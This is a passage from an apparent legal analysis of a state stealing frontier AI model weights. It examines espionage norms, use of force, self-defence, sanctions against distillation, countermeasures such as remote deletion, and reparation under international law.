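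### Whether a separate rule is forming

No treaty clearly forbids a state to steal commercial secrets abroad, so any ban would have to come from customary law. CCDCOE reports that the prevailing view is that custom does not ban economic cyber espionage. Several writers, including the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts, think that general international law treats it like any other espionage. Fidler went further, arguing that states practise and tolerate spying so widely that neither economic nor other espionage is wrongful. He noted that the Obama administration did not claim that economic espionage violated international law, even in its 2013 strategy against trade-secret theft.

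CCDCOE also points out that the UN experts left economic espionage out of their 2015 list of norms. The omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because their report came out in July, two months before Xi's visit to Washington. But the experts still did not add economic espionage when they revisited the list in 2021.

Those who see a rule forming point to the number and variety of states that accepted the American distinction. China apparently did so for the first time in the 2015 text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*. Britain then reached a similar agreement with China, and Germany planned one, according to ORF's *The US-China Cyber Agreement*. Burke argues that the G20 text carries more weight than a statement by a few like-minded allies would, because many G20 members are competitors. A 2023 policy brief for the T20, the network of think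 tanks that advises the G20, still cited the G20 text as a commitment.

Baker considers the norm dead. He notes that neither China nor the G20 has renewed its pledge, that people routinely accuse France and Israel of spying for their companies, and that British law lists the country's economic well-being among the legitimate purposes of intelligence. He wants the United States to try commercial espionage, starting with defence contractors and perhaps companies that make dual-use technology, which could easily include AI developers. The norm would lose its main sponsor if the United States followed this advice.

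Baker is probably too quick to dismiss the norm's value as a political standard, since governments can still hold one another to a promise they haven't renewed. But the record contains little evidence of customary law. The White House's *G-20 Summit in Antalya, Turkey* (2015) presented the G20 text as a norm of responsible state behaviour, a term that governments at the UN use for voluntary standards. China publicly opposes the theft of commercial secrets and denies that it took the American background-check records, but neither position shows that it thinks international law forbids such theft.

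The law might also develop through the duty to prevent harm to other states. *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace* (2024), a book on due diligence, calls economic harm an "emerging category" of significant cyber harm. If states accepted that view, the victim state would have a stronger claim against a government that let a company steal the weights. It would still have to overcome the objections of states that reject any such duty in cyberspace.

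Some commentators want governments to apply the G20 norm to AI explicitly. *Economic espionage in the AI age demands new responses*, a 2026 article in the Australian publication The Strategist, lists model weights among the possible targets of attack. It calls for coordinated diplomatic and economic responses to state-sponsored theft, to make clear that AI has no "grey-zone exemption". The norm already covers weights stolen to help a company, so saying so explicitly would mainly warn potential thieves. Distillation by companies is harder to include because the norm covers only theft that a state conducts or supports.

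Confirming the norm would also let the intelligence service keep its copy. To prohibit that, governments would have to drop the requirement of commercial intent, at least for model weights. The United States would then be promising not to steal a Chinese developer's model even for national security, which it has never offered to do for any other technology.

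## Whether the theft could count as force or an armed attack

A government that finds no treaty against the theft may want to call it an attack. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" between states, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Security Council can also authorise force, and a state can consent to it on its own territory, but a victim state with neither authorisation nor consent can rely only on Article 51.

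In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice set a higher threshold for an armed attack than for a use of force, based on scale and effects. A mere frontier incident does not meet that threshold. The Court also held that the United States had indirectly used force against Nicaragua by arming and training the contras, but not by funding them.

Most governments accept the two thresholds, but the United States claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, call this position an outlier. If the United States were the victim in the running case, its position would still require it to show that copying a file was a use of force, but not that it was an armed attack.

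Schmitt and Pakkam found that every state that has addressed the question judges a cyber operation by its consequences. Israel gives the example of hacking a railway network to make trains collide, and New Zealand gives the example of disabling a nuclear reactor's cooling. Governments have been slow to call even sabotage a use of force. The Stuxnet virus, discovered in 2010, wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and many lawyers consider it a use of force. But Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, two American law professors, note in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that no state has said so.

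### The Tallinn Manual's factors

The *Tallinn Manual*'s experts listed eight main factors that they expected governments to weigh when deciding whether a cyber operation counted as force. The factors are predictions, not legal tests. They first appeared in the 2013 edition, and *Tallinn Manual 2.0* kept them with little change. Jensen, a member of both expert groups, writes in the article *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* that more than fifty states commented on the second edition before it was finished. Denmark has since endorsed all eight factors, while France, Sweden and the United States have drawn up their own lists.

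| Factor | What it asks | The remote intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much injury, damage or other harm the operation causes | Nobody is hurt and the servers keep running |
| Immediacy | How soon the harm appears | None appears during the 20 days of copying |
| Directness | Whether the harm follows without other causes in between | Someone must first decide to use the copy, and for what |
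| Invasiveness | How far the operation intrudes on a secure system | Very far |
| Measurability | How precisely the victim can count the effects | The 2 terabytes are exact, but the lost advantage is a guess |
| Military character | Whether the operation has a link to military operations | Weak, unless armed forces use the model |
| State involvement | How closely the state is tied to the operation | Its own officers carry it out |
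| Presumptive legality | Whether international law generally permits acts of this kind | It does not forbid espionage as such |

Invasiveness and state involvement support the victim state's case, and measurability partly does. But severity is the only factor that can settle the question alone, and it weighs against the victim state. The experts thought that even a highly invasive operation would probably not be force if it caused only inconvenience. They also considered similar acts, writing that cyber espionage is not a use of force, however invasive, and agreeing that neither gathering intelligence nor stealing data is an armed attack.

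The victim state could still argue about directness. The experts would count every reasonably foreseeable consequence of an operation, so if hackers sabotage a water treatment plant, the illness of people who drink the water counts too. A state that steals a model capable of finding software flaws will foreseeably use it to find some. However, contaminated water makes people ill without any further decision, whereas the stolen model harms no one until the acting state chooses a target, and that state may use the model to translate documents instead.

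Whether the theft counts as force or an armed attack depends on its effects, so the answer is the same if the thief is a recruited employee or the servers are abroad. A private company acting for itself cannot breach Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, because the article binds only states.

### Economic loss as force

The French and Dutch positions give the victim state some support. According to the French defence ministry's text in CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*, a cyberattack could be an armed attack if it caused "considerable physical or economic damage". The Dutch government says more cautiously, in CCDCOE's *National position of the Netherlands (2019)*, that it "cannot be ruled out" that an operation with a very serious financial or economic impact is a use of force. Norway and Denmark have made similar statements about attacks on a country's financial system.

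All four governments seem to have in mind an economy that stops working. France gives the example of a critical infrastructure failure that could paralyse much of the country and claim many victims. The theft in the running case has no such effect. The developer spent $2 billion on the model, but it did not lose that amount in the theft. Even a loss of the full sum would equal only 0.1 per cent of a year's output in a $2 trillion economy, or about nine hours' worth.

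The state's loss of its technological lead might be worth far more than $2 billion. But it is a loss of competitive position, and governments have refused to treat even deliberate economic pressure as force. The conference that drafted the Charter in 1945 rejected a proposal to include economic pressure in the ban on force. The manual's experts could not agree whether hackers who crashed the New York Stock Exchange would have carried out an armed attack, and the Netherlands says there is no international consensus that an operation can be an armed attack if it causes no deaths, damage or destruction. So even if the Dutch statement on force covered the theft, the victim state would have shown only a use of force, not the armed attack it needs to claim a right of self-defence.

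The French position fits the theft better where it says that "penetrating military systems in order to compromise French defence capabilities" could be a use of force even without physical damage. If the victim state's armed forces rely on the model to defend their networks, the acting state can use the weights to test attacks on an identical copy until one succeeds. This weakens the defence without interfering with it directly. If the acting state's officers took the file from a military network for that purpose, the victim state would have an arguable claim under the French view that the theft was a use of force.

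The claim would probably still fail, because it would classify much ordinary spying as force. Stealing the plans of a radar system also helps an enemy get past it, and governments have long treated such theft as espionage. France distinguishes force from an armed attack, particularly where the effects are limited or reversible.

### Weights as a weapon, and thefts counted together

Some models can find and exploit software flaws, so a lawyer might describe the weights as a weapon. The International Court of Justice has said that the ban on force applies whatever weapons a state uses, so a state that attacks with a model can breach it. But taking a weapon is different from using one. If foreign soldiers seized a missile battery, that would be force because they had used armed violence on another state's territory, whereas an intelligence officer who copies a file uses no violence.

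Acquiring a dangerous capability is not normally force either. The Court said in the Nicaragua case that no general rule limits how heavily a state may arm itself, apart from limits the state has accepted. Corn and Jensen think it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI could amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States. A state that steals a model gets something it could lawfully have built, and the theft adds only an intrusion that did no damage.

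In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin (2025) regards the law's neglect of peacetime preparation as a serious failing, especially for disruptive technologies, and proposes rules on just preparation for war. This argument may be a good reason to change the law, but it also suggests that the existing rules don't cover the acquisition of a model.

The victim state might instead argue that several thefts together amount to an armed attack. The manual's experts agreed that related incidents by the same attacker can form one armed attack even if none would qualify separately. France and Singapore take the same view, and NATO said in 2023 that a "cumulative set of malicious cyber activities" could reach the threshold. But this approach adds up the effects of the incidents, and thefts that damage nothing add up only to a larger economic loss. The argument would be much stronger if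 the same service had also disabled power stations or hospitals, because the thefts might then be part of a larger attack.

Even if a government classed the theft as an armed attack, it would need convincing proof of who was responsible before using force, a burden that the Netherlands calls "a heavy one". Force must also be necessary to stop or prevent an attack. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a state discovers who blacked out part of its power grid only after the power is back on, when self-defence is no longer necessary to repel the attack. A state that learns of the theft only after the copying has finished is in much the same position. The acting state still has the copy, but holding it is not an attack in progress.

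### The atomic bomb secrets

The theft of the atomic bomb's design is the closest historical comparison. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Britain identified him in 1949, and in March 1950 a London court sentenced him to 14 years in prison under the Official Secrets Act. An American court convicted Julius and Ethel Rosenberg of conspiracy to commit espionage in 1951, and the United States executed them two years later. Neither government claimed that the Soviet Union had carried out an armed attack by obtaining the secrets.

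When Judge Irving Kaufman sentenced the Rosenbergs, he said that in his opinion their conduct had already caused the Communist aggression in Korea and more than 50,000 casualties. Yet the United States justified fighting in Korea as a response to North Korea's armed attack on the South, not to the theft of atomic secrets.

The precedent has limits. The Soviet Union was an ally in 1945, and Fuchs passed on much of his information before the UN Charter took effect that October. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb by the time Britain caught him, so fear may explain the restraint just as well as law does. The Soviet Union also took four years to build its bomb, while a state with enough chips could run a stolen model within days. A shorter delay makes the theft more dangerous, but running the model is still a separate act from taking it.

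### If the acting state uses the model to attack

If the acting state used the model six months after the theft to break into the victim's power grid, and the blackout killed hospital patients, that operation could well be an armed attack, depending on the number of deaths and the extent of the damage. The same would be true if the acting state had trained the model itself. The earlier theft would help the victim state prove who was responsible, but it would not make the blackout any graver.

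The acting state could also breach the ban on force by giving the model to others. The manual's experts extended the Nicaragua ruling on arming and training to cover software. They concluded that a state uses force if it gives an organised group both malware and the training to use it for cyberattacks against another state. A copy of the weights that the acting state had adapted for hacking would be a close equivalent of the malware. Selling the model to the same group with no help or instructions would be harder to classify. Publishing it for anyone to download would be harder still, because the state would not be equipping any particular group to fight.

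A threat can be unlawful even if no attack follows. The experts thought that building up a capability for cyberattacks is not in itself a threat of force, but that a leader who announces an intention to use it against another state violates the ban on threats. The acting state would breach Article 2(4) just by threatening to use the stolen model to attack the victim's dams unless the victim lifted sanctions. The victim state still could not respond with force unless an attack was imminent.

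### Self-defence against an expected attack

Article 51 mentions only an attack that "occurs", but most governments that have addressed the point accept that a state may act against an imminent one. The African Union is more doubtful and calls the question controversial. The older test of imminence comes from a letter that Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote in 1842 about a British raid on an American steamer, the Caroline. The need to act had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

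Most of the manual's experts thought this test unworkable for cyberattacks, which can arrive without warning. They preferred to ask whether the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and whether the victim will lose its last chance to defend itself if it waits. That chance may come well before the attack. Australia has adopted the experts' test, and Schmitt and Pakkam presume that the United States would agree.

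The newer test is less strict about timing but still requires a decision to attack. The experts considered malicious software hidden in another state's systems an imminent armed attack if it is set to go off under conditions that will probably occur. If the intruder can activate it remotely, they considered it only a capability until the intruder decides to use it. Stolen weights on a server in the acting state are further from an attack than either kind of software, because they are not in the victim's systems.

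Possession of the model would matter if the victim state also had evidence of a planned attack. For example, it might intercept an order to shut down hospital power on a certain date and know where the team was working, but be unable to discover which flaws the team would exploit. It could then lawfully strike first if nothing milder would work. It could not lawfully do so if it knew only that a hostile state had the model. France accepts force against an attack that is about to happen in "an imminent and certain manner" but rejects what it calls preventive self-defence.

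The victim state may also find it hard to show that force is necessary, because it still has the original model. It can use the model to find and repair the flaws in its own systems that the other state could find with the stolen copy. Force would be easier to justify if the repairs would take months and an attack was days away.

Those who would loosen the rule are mainly worried about superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every strategically important field. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes other writers' forecast that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival were about to build such a system alone, and would use force to stop it. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", so a state that threatens to sabotage the project is defending itself.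 In legal terms, the last chance to resist such a system might come before it was finished, and waiting for a decision to attack would then be too late.

This argument about danger is serious, but accepting it would mean dropping the requirement that a state has decided to attack, which states have been reluctant to do even for nuclear weapons. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. State practice since then is less clear. Israel and the United States also claimed self-defence when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and governments disagreed about whether the strikes were lawful.

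Other proposals would authorise force more openly. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for "Protective Actions" against states that develop superintelligence, including narrowly targeted airstrikes if diplomacy fails. However, a treaty cannot remove the Charter's protection from a state that never joined that treaty, and under Article 103 the Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty. Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, would permit pre-emptive self-defence against grave threats that are not imminent, but only where an AI system authorises the response. They address the defender's AI, not the attacker's, and call their position "highly provocative".

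A looser rule would also work against the victim state, which had the model first. If holding a sufficiently powerful model justified force, the acting state could lawfully have bombed the developer's data centre before the theft. After the theft, each state could use the same justification to attack the other.

### What the Security Council could do

The Security Council can act without finding that anyone used force. Under Article 39 of the Charter, it may decide that a situation is a "threat to the peace", even if no state has broken the law, and then impose measures that bind all UN members. It could order the acting state to delete its copy and admit inspectors. It could also forbid other states from selling the acting state advanced chips or renting it computing power. If it thought such measures inadequate, it could authorise force.

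The Council has sometimes treated a whole category of conduct as a threat. In resolution 1540 (2004), it treated the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons this way and required every state to keep them from non-state groups. The Council could legally do the same for models that help people build such weapons. That might suit the main AI powers, since they all have an interest in keeping their models away from terrorists.

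The Security Council would struggle to punish a theft by a major power. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Several of these states have intelligence services capable of stealing frontier weights. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it imposes sanctions, so the accused state could veto the measures against itself. The Council was able to authorise force in Korea in 1950 only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings.

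The Security Council would be more likely to respond to a theft by a state without a veto, provided that no permanent member protected that state. The Council repeatedly sanctioned North Korea for its nuclear programme, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions. Casting a veto does put a state under slight political pressure, because since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after every veto, where the state can expect to have to explain itself.

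### If the two states are already at war

War changes the legal position of the people who carry out the theft more than the legality of the theft. The Hague Regulations of 1907 permit the warring sides to gather information about each other. But a soldier caught spying in civilian clothes on enemy territory loses the right to prisoner-of-war status and may face trial. Officers who copy the weights while in their own country are not spies in this sense, and if the victim state later captures them in uniform, they are ordinary prisoners of war. The recruited employee is a civilian, and the victim state can prosecute her under its criminal law.

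Copying the weights would probably not be an "attack" in wartime either. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* explains that a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". France says that gathering data by hacking a system does not meet this definition, but that stopping equipment from providing its service does. On the French view, deleting the weights from the developer's servers would therefore be an attack. Most of the manual's experts thought that data is not an "object" that the rules on attacks protect, so deleting a stored backup that no system was using might not count as an attack.

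Civilian buildings are protected, so the enemy may bomb the developer's laboratory only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A laboratory that trains targeting models for the army probably meets this test, but one that sells only a consumer chatbot does not. A data centre that serves both the army and hospitals may be a lawful target, but the attacker must take precautions and call off the strike if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. The engineers are usually civilians, so their deaths count as civilian harm.

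If the weights are stored in a neutral host state, the warring sides must generally keep their attacks out of its territory. The Netherlands says that a neutral state, for its part, may not deny one side access to its computer systems while allowing the other to use them. A host would therefore put its neutrality in doubt if, after the theft, it expelled the acting state's customers from its data centres but let the victim's armed forces keep running the model there.

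## What the victim state may lawfully do in response

The victim state can respond in many ways without using force. Some responses break no obligation, so the state may use them even if the copying was lawful spying or it has blamed the wrong state. Others would be unlawful without an excuse, which depends on the government being right about the facts and the law. A cautious adviser therefore starts with expulsions, indictments and sanctions.

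### Expulsions, indictments and sanctions

The victim state may respond with retorsion, which is an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. It might expel diplomats, cancel a summit, end joint research or stop granting visas that no treaty requires. In CCDCOE's *Economic cyber espionage*, the victim of a similar theft expels several diplomats, only one of whom it links to the theft. The expulsions are lawful because a host government never has to justify expelling a diplomat. The accused state denies everything and expels the same number.

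Indictments also carry little legal risk. CCDCOE treats them as an exercise of the victim state's criminal jurisdiction, with no direct bearing on whether anyone broke international law. The accused officers might claim the immunity that foreign officials generally have for official acts, but courts have long tried captured spies who were not diplomats. The practical difficulty is that the acting state will not hand over its officers. An indictment still makes some of the evidence public and foreign travel risky for the officers. The recruited employee is much easier to prosecute, since the police can arrest her.

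Economic sanctions are usually lawful too. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice said that a state need not keep trading with another longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it. The victim state can therefore stop selling advanced chips to the acting state if it has not promised to sell them. Kurosaki notes that the United States has used sanctions and indictments against state-linked hackers since 2014, when it charged officers of the Chinese army. He objects that these measures penalize the theft after it happens and don't protect the weights.

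### American measures against distillation

The American response to distillation in 2026, which began with warnings, suggests how a government might use these tools after a theft of weights. On April 23 the White House science office published a memorandum promising to share information with AI companies and to "explore a range of measures" against the distillers. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

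Congress was already considering the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that extract the capabilities of American models. Officials would publish the names and vote on adding the companies to the Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The president could also freeze the companies' property in the United States. The Center for Data Innovation, which wants some changes to the bill, notes that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously.

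However, the bill might not cover the running case. It mentions model weights among the capabilities that worry Congress, but it defines an extraction attack in terms of "querying", or putting questions to the model. Officers who break into a server and copy the weights don't need to do that. Congress could close this gap by adding a short reference to unauthorised access to stored weights.

The US executive branch was slower to punish companies than to accuse them. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the US treasury secretary said sanctions and listings would be "on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for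 Open-Weight AI Models*). In September, three agencies accused six companies by name. The government had still not put any company on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

The law probably did not hold the government back. A listing requires only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company is acting or may act against American security or foreign policy interests. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls this a relatively low threshold. A government that is 63 per cent sure who took the weights could probably meet that threshold but probably could not justify a countermeasure before an international court.

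On November 19 the United States restricted the distillers' access to computing power through a new Commerce Department rule, which requires licences where data centres outside China would supply Chinese companies with large amounts of it from advanced American chips. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. A similar rule would be useful after a theft of weights if the acting state wanted to sell access to the model, but it would barely affect an intelligence service that runs a single copy.

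Just Security recommends raising the pressure in steps, first by adding the distillers to the Entity List, then by banning American cloud companies from selling them training capacity, and finally by freezing all their property. At each step, the government would say what the distillers must do to have the measures lifted. Setting such conditions would also be sensible after a theft of weights, since the state that took them has little reason to delete its copy if the sanctions will stay in place regardless. International law doesn't require these conditions, because a state may continue retorsion for as long as it likes.

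The targeted state can respond with restrictions of its own. On June 22 China barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American organisations because the United States had expanded its list of Chinese military companies, as Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports. The ten include two rare-earth producers. According to Just Security, restricting critical minerals is China's most consequential way of retaliating, because the United States has little capacity to refine some of them.

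### When a sanction breaks an obligation

A sanction is not retorsion if it breaches a treaty obligation to the target state. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that the American trade embargo breached a friendship treaty between the two countries, though not the customary rule against intervention. In 2023 the Court held that American measures against the assets of Iranian companies breached a 1955 treaty with Iran, and that the United States owed compensation.

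The victim state's adviser should therefore check every treaty with the acting state before approving a list of sanctions. WTO rules forbid most export bans between members, though a government can invoke the security exception, as the United States did when China challenged its chip controls in 2022. An investment treaty may protect the assets of the acting state's national AI company if it has a subsidiary in the victim state. The United States must also admit foreign diplomats to the United Nations headquarters in New York. The House bill makes an exception for that duty, but not for promises about trade or investment. The bill lets the president decide whether to freeze any assets, so he could avoid a breach by not using that power.

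Sanctions that reach into other countries can also draw the objection that the sanctioning state has exceeded its jurisdiction. The European Community made this objection in 1982, when the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The November rule tightens restrictions on chip sales to data centres run by third parties abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A country that hosts such data centres could object on the same ground, though it might choose not to so that it keeps receiving the chips.

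### The conditions for countermeasures

If sanctions achieve nothing, the victim state may want to suspend an obligation it owes the acting state. Articles 49 to 54 of the Articles on State Responsibility allow this under strict conditions.

The acting state must have committed an internationally wrongful act against the responding state. The remote intrusion probably does not qualify in the view of a government that finds a breach of sovereignty only where there is damage or loss of function. The victim state has a better case over the recruited employee's theft, so the calculations below assume that she took the weights on the acting state's instructions and that this was a breach.

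The victim state may use the countermeasure only to make the acting state stop its breach and repair the harm, not to punish it. The victim state must end the countermeasure once the acting state has complied. If it announced that it would suspend a treaty for five years whether or not the acting state complied, that would be punishment.

Before acting, the victim state must demand compliance, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It may skip the announcement and the offer if it must act urgently to preserve its rights. The United Kingdom goes further and denies that a state must always give notice of a countermeasure against a cyber operation, because notice could reveal the state's capabilities. Whether notice is required matters a good deal for remote deletion, because an officer who has been warned can copy the 2-terabyte file to a portable disk in a little over an hour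 at 500 megabytes a second.

The response must also be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the seriousness of the breach and the rights at stake. The two sides' losses need not be equal. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from changing to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris. In response, the United States planned to stop Air France's flights to Los Angeles. This would have cost Air France more than Pan Am had lost, but the arbitrators did not find it clearly disproportionate, because the dispute also concerned a principle that mattered beyond the one route.

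The victim state must, as far as possible, choose a measure that lets it later resume the obligation it suspended. It may not suspend some obligations at all, including the ban on force, basic human rights and the protection of diplomats. For example, CCDCOE says that hacking the acting state's diplomats would not be a lawful countermeasure, even if one of them took part in the theft. If the wrongful act has ended and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, the victim state must suspend its countermeasures as long as the acting state takes part in good faith.

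### A theft that is already over

The copying will usually have finished by the time the victim state responds. The victim state may still take countermeasures, because it may use them to obtain reparation as well as to stop a breach. But it can demand that the other state stop only if the breach is continuing, and Article 14 distinguishes a continuing breach from a completed one whose effects continue.

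According to CCDCOE, the breach in its example probably ended when the victim state expelled the diplomats and arrested the insider, even if removing the intruders' software took longer. It is less sure whether the breach would have ended if the military unit had kept maintaining that software. In the running case, the victim state could argue that the breach continues if the acting state still has a way into the developer's network. This is harder to argue if the intruders have gone and the acting state has only its copy of the weights.

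Whether the breach continues while the acting state keeps the weights depends on which obligation the theft breached. A state that occupies an embassy is in breach for as long as it stays, because its duty to leave the embassy alone applies every day. Sovereignty protects the victim state's territory, and the acting state can keep and run the copy without touching that territory again, so possession of the weights is probably an effect of a completed breach. The victim state could compare the copy to a ship that a foreign navy has seized and refuses to release, but the developer, unlike the ship's owner, still has its property. The victim state has a stronger argument for a continuing breach if the national AI company sells the stolen model and the acting state's courts refuse to hear the developer, because the failure to protect a trade secret can last as long as the refusal.

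The closest case on the later use of secretly obtained information is Timor-Leste v. Australia. In December 2013, Australian intelligence officers searched the Canberra office of a lawyer for Timor-Leste and took documents and data. Timor-Leste said the material included correspondence about its arbitration against Australia over an oil and gas treaty. In that arbitration, it accused Australia of bugging its cabinet room. Timor-Leste asked the International Court of Justice to order Australia to return the material and destroy every copy.

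Australia promised that its officials would use the material only for national security purposes. The Court said in March 2014 that the promise reduced the risk to Timor-Leste but did not remove it, and that a breach of confidentiality might be impossible to repair. It ordered Australia to keep the documents, the data and all copies under seal, and to ensure that nobody used the contents to Timor-Leste's disadvantage while the case went on. Australia returned the material in 2015, and Timor-Leste withdrew the case.

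The order helps the victim state because the Court treated use of the contents as a danger separate from the search, which was already over. The victim state could likewise ask that the acting state seal the weights and every copy, and not run the model until the two governments have settled the dispute. The acting state might offer to keep the model for its intelligence service and away from companies, which would resemble Australia's promise.

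But the Court was only protecting rights that might turn out to exist, and it never decided whether the search was unlawful. The rights concerned a state's communications with its lawyers, which have a much stronger claim to secrecy than a company's software. The victim state would also need a court with jurisdiction. Australia and Timor-Leste had both accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, but the United States, China and Russia have not.

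### What the acting state would owe

A state that has committed a wrongful act must restore the earlier situation if it can, and pay for whatever damage remains. For stolen weights, restitution would have to mean deleting every copy, including compressed and retrained versions. Returning a copy, as one would return a stolen painting, would be pointless because the developer has the original and the acting state could keep another copy.

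To show that it has deleted the model, the acting state could offer access logs, a list of everyone who received the file, and inspections of the data centres that ran it. A video of an engineer erasing a disk would prove almost nothing, and even the stronger measures would miss a copy on a disk hidden elsewhere. The victim state should therefore also ask for a binding promise not to use or pass on the model, so that any later use is a new breach, whether or not the original theft was one.

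Deleting the stolen weights would not remove everything the acting state gained. Any researchers who had studied the model's design would still know it, and the state may have used the model's outputs to train a model of its own. The victim state could demand that the new model be deleted too, but the Articles excuse restitution where the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit, and the acting state would argue that most of the work in the new model was its own.

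Compensation would cover the rest. A tribunal would look at provable losses and would be unlikely to award the $2 billion that the developer spent on training, because the developer can still use and sell the model. Suppose the national AI company takes customers who would have paid the developer $300 million a year for two years and cost it $120 million a year to serve. The developer's lost profit is $360 million. If only the intelligence service uses the copy, the developer may have lost no customers, and the victim state would have to put a price on its lost security advantage. The victim state could also ask for a formal admission of the breach or an apology, which the acting state might find harder to give than money.

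Even an award of compensation does not guarantee payment. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to compensate Britain for the damage in the Corfu Channel, but the two governments did not settle the debt until 1992.

### Three countermeasures compared

Suppose the provable loss is $360 million and the acting state has ignored a formal demand to delete its copies. The victim state is considering three measures.

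The victim state could suspend an aviation treaty that allows the acting state's airlines to fly to its cities. If those routes bring the airlines $400 million a year, a six-month suspension would cost them $200 million in sales. The victim state could also freeze $360 million of the $40 billion that the acting state's central bank keeps there. Or it could break into the acting state's data centre and delete the stolen weights.

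| Measure | Is it proportionate? | Can the victim state reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend flights for six months | Probably, since the cost is below the provable loss | Yes, flights can resume, though the airlines don't recover lost sales |
| Freeze $360 million | Probably, since the sum matches the loss | Yes, it can release the money with interest |
| Delete the copy remotely | Probably, if nothing else is affected | Only in part, because the acting state's own changes to the model disappear |

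Suspending flights would be the easiest countermeasure to defend because it is public, it ends when the acting state complies, and arbitrators have accepted something similar. A countermeasure need not fall on the people responsible or concern the same subject as the breach, so the fact that the airlines had no part in the theft would not rule it out. The victim state should expect the acting state to suspend the victim's flights in return.

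State immunity generally protects the central bank's deposits from foreign courts, but lawyers disagree about whether it also protects them from a freeze ordered by a government. If it does, the victim state can still justify the freeze as a countermeasure, provided that it keeps the money intact. At 4 per cent interest, $360 million earns $14.4 million a year, which the victim state should credit to the account. The whole $40 billion is about 111 times the provable loss, so freezing all of it would be very hard to justify. Handing the frozen money to the developer would compensate it, but would probably not be a lawful countermeasure, because the victim state could no longer give the money back.

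Deleting the stolen weights seems the fairest measure, since it takes from the acting state only what it had no right to take, but it may not qualify as a countermeasure. A countermeasure is supposed to induce the wrongdoer to comply, whereas with deletion the victim state acts in the wrongdoer's place. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice rejected Britain's argument that it could enter Albanian waters to collect evidence itself. The victim state can answer that the Articles on State Responsibility were written to prevent escalation, and that erasing one file is milder than stopping flights. That argument is reasonable, but no tribunal has ruled on it.

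Deletion may also fail. If the acting state has five copies and the victim state has an 80 per cent chance of finding and erasing each one, it has about a 33 per cent chance of erasing them all. It has no chance if any copy is offline. The victim state would find it hard to present a measure that can't succeed as a way to restore the earlier situation, and the attempt would be a further intrusion that the acting state could complain about.

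The victim state would have a better case if it encrypted the file and kept the key. The acting state could not run the model, but the victim state could undo the measure and could offer to do so in a settlement. Encryption comes closer to what Article 49 requires, and it gives the acting state a reason to negotiate, at least until it finds a backup.

Whether either measure is lawful depends on where the copy is. The victim state may take countermeasures only against the state that wronged it. If that state runs the model on rented servers in a third country, breaking into those servers may violate the third country's rights, and the theft would not excuse the violation.

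### Necessity as a basis for deletion

The plea of necessity under Article 25 could cover deleting a copy in a third country, or one held by a company whose government had no part in the theft, because the plea requires no prior wrong by the state affected. Deletion must be the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. The victim state cannot rely on the plea if it contributed to the peril.

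In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off the English coast, outside British waters, and began to leak oil. After attempts to save the ship failed, the British government bombed it to burn the oil. No state protested, and the International Law Commission later used the case to illustrate necessity. Deleting a dangerous file from someone else's server is similar in that a government would be destroying foreign property to prevent harm to its own people.

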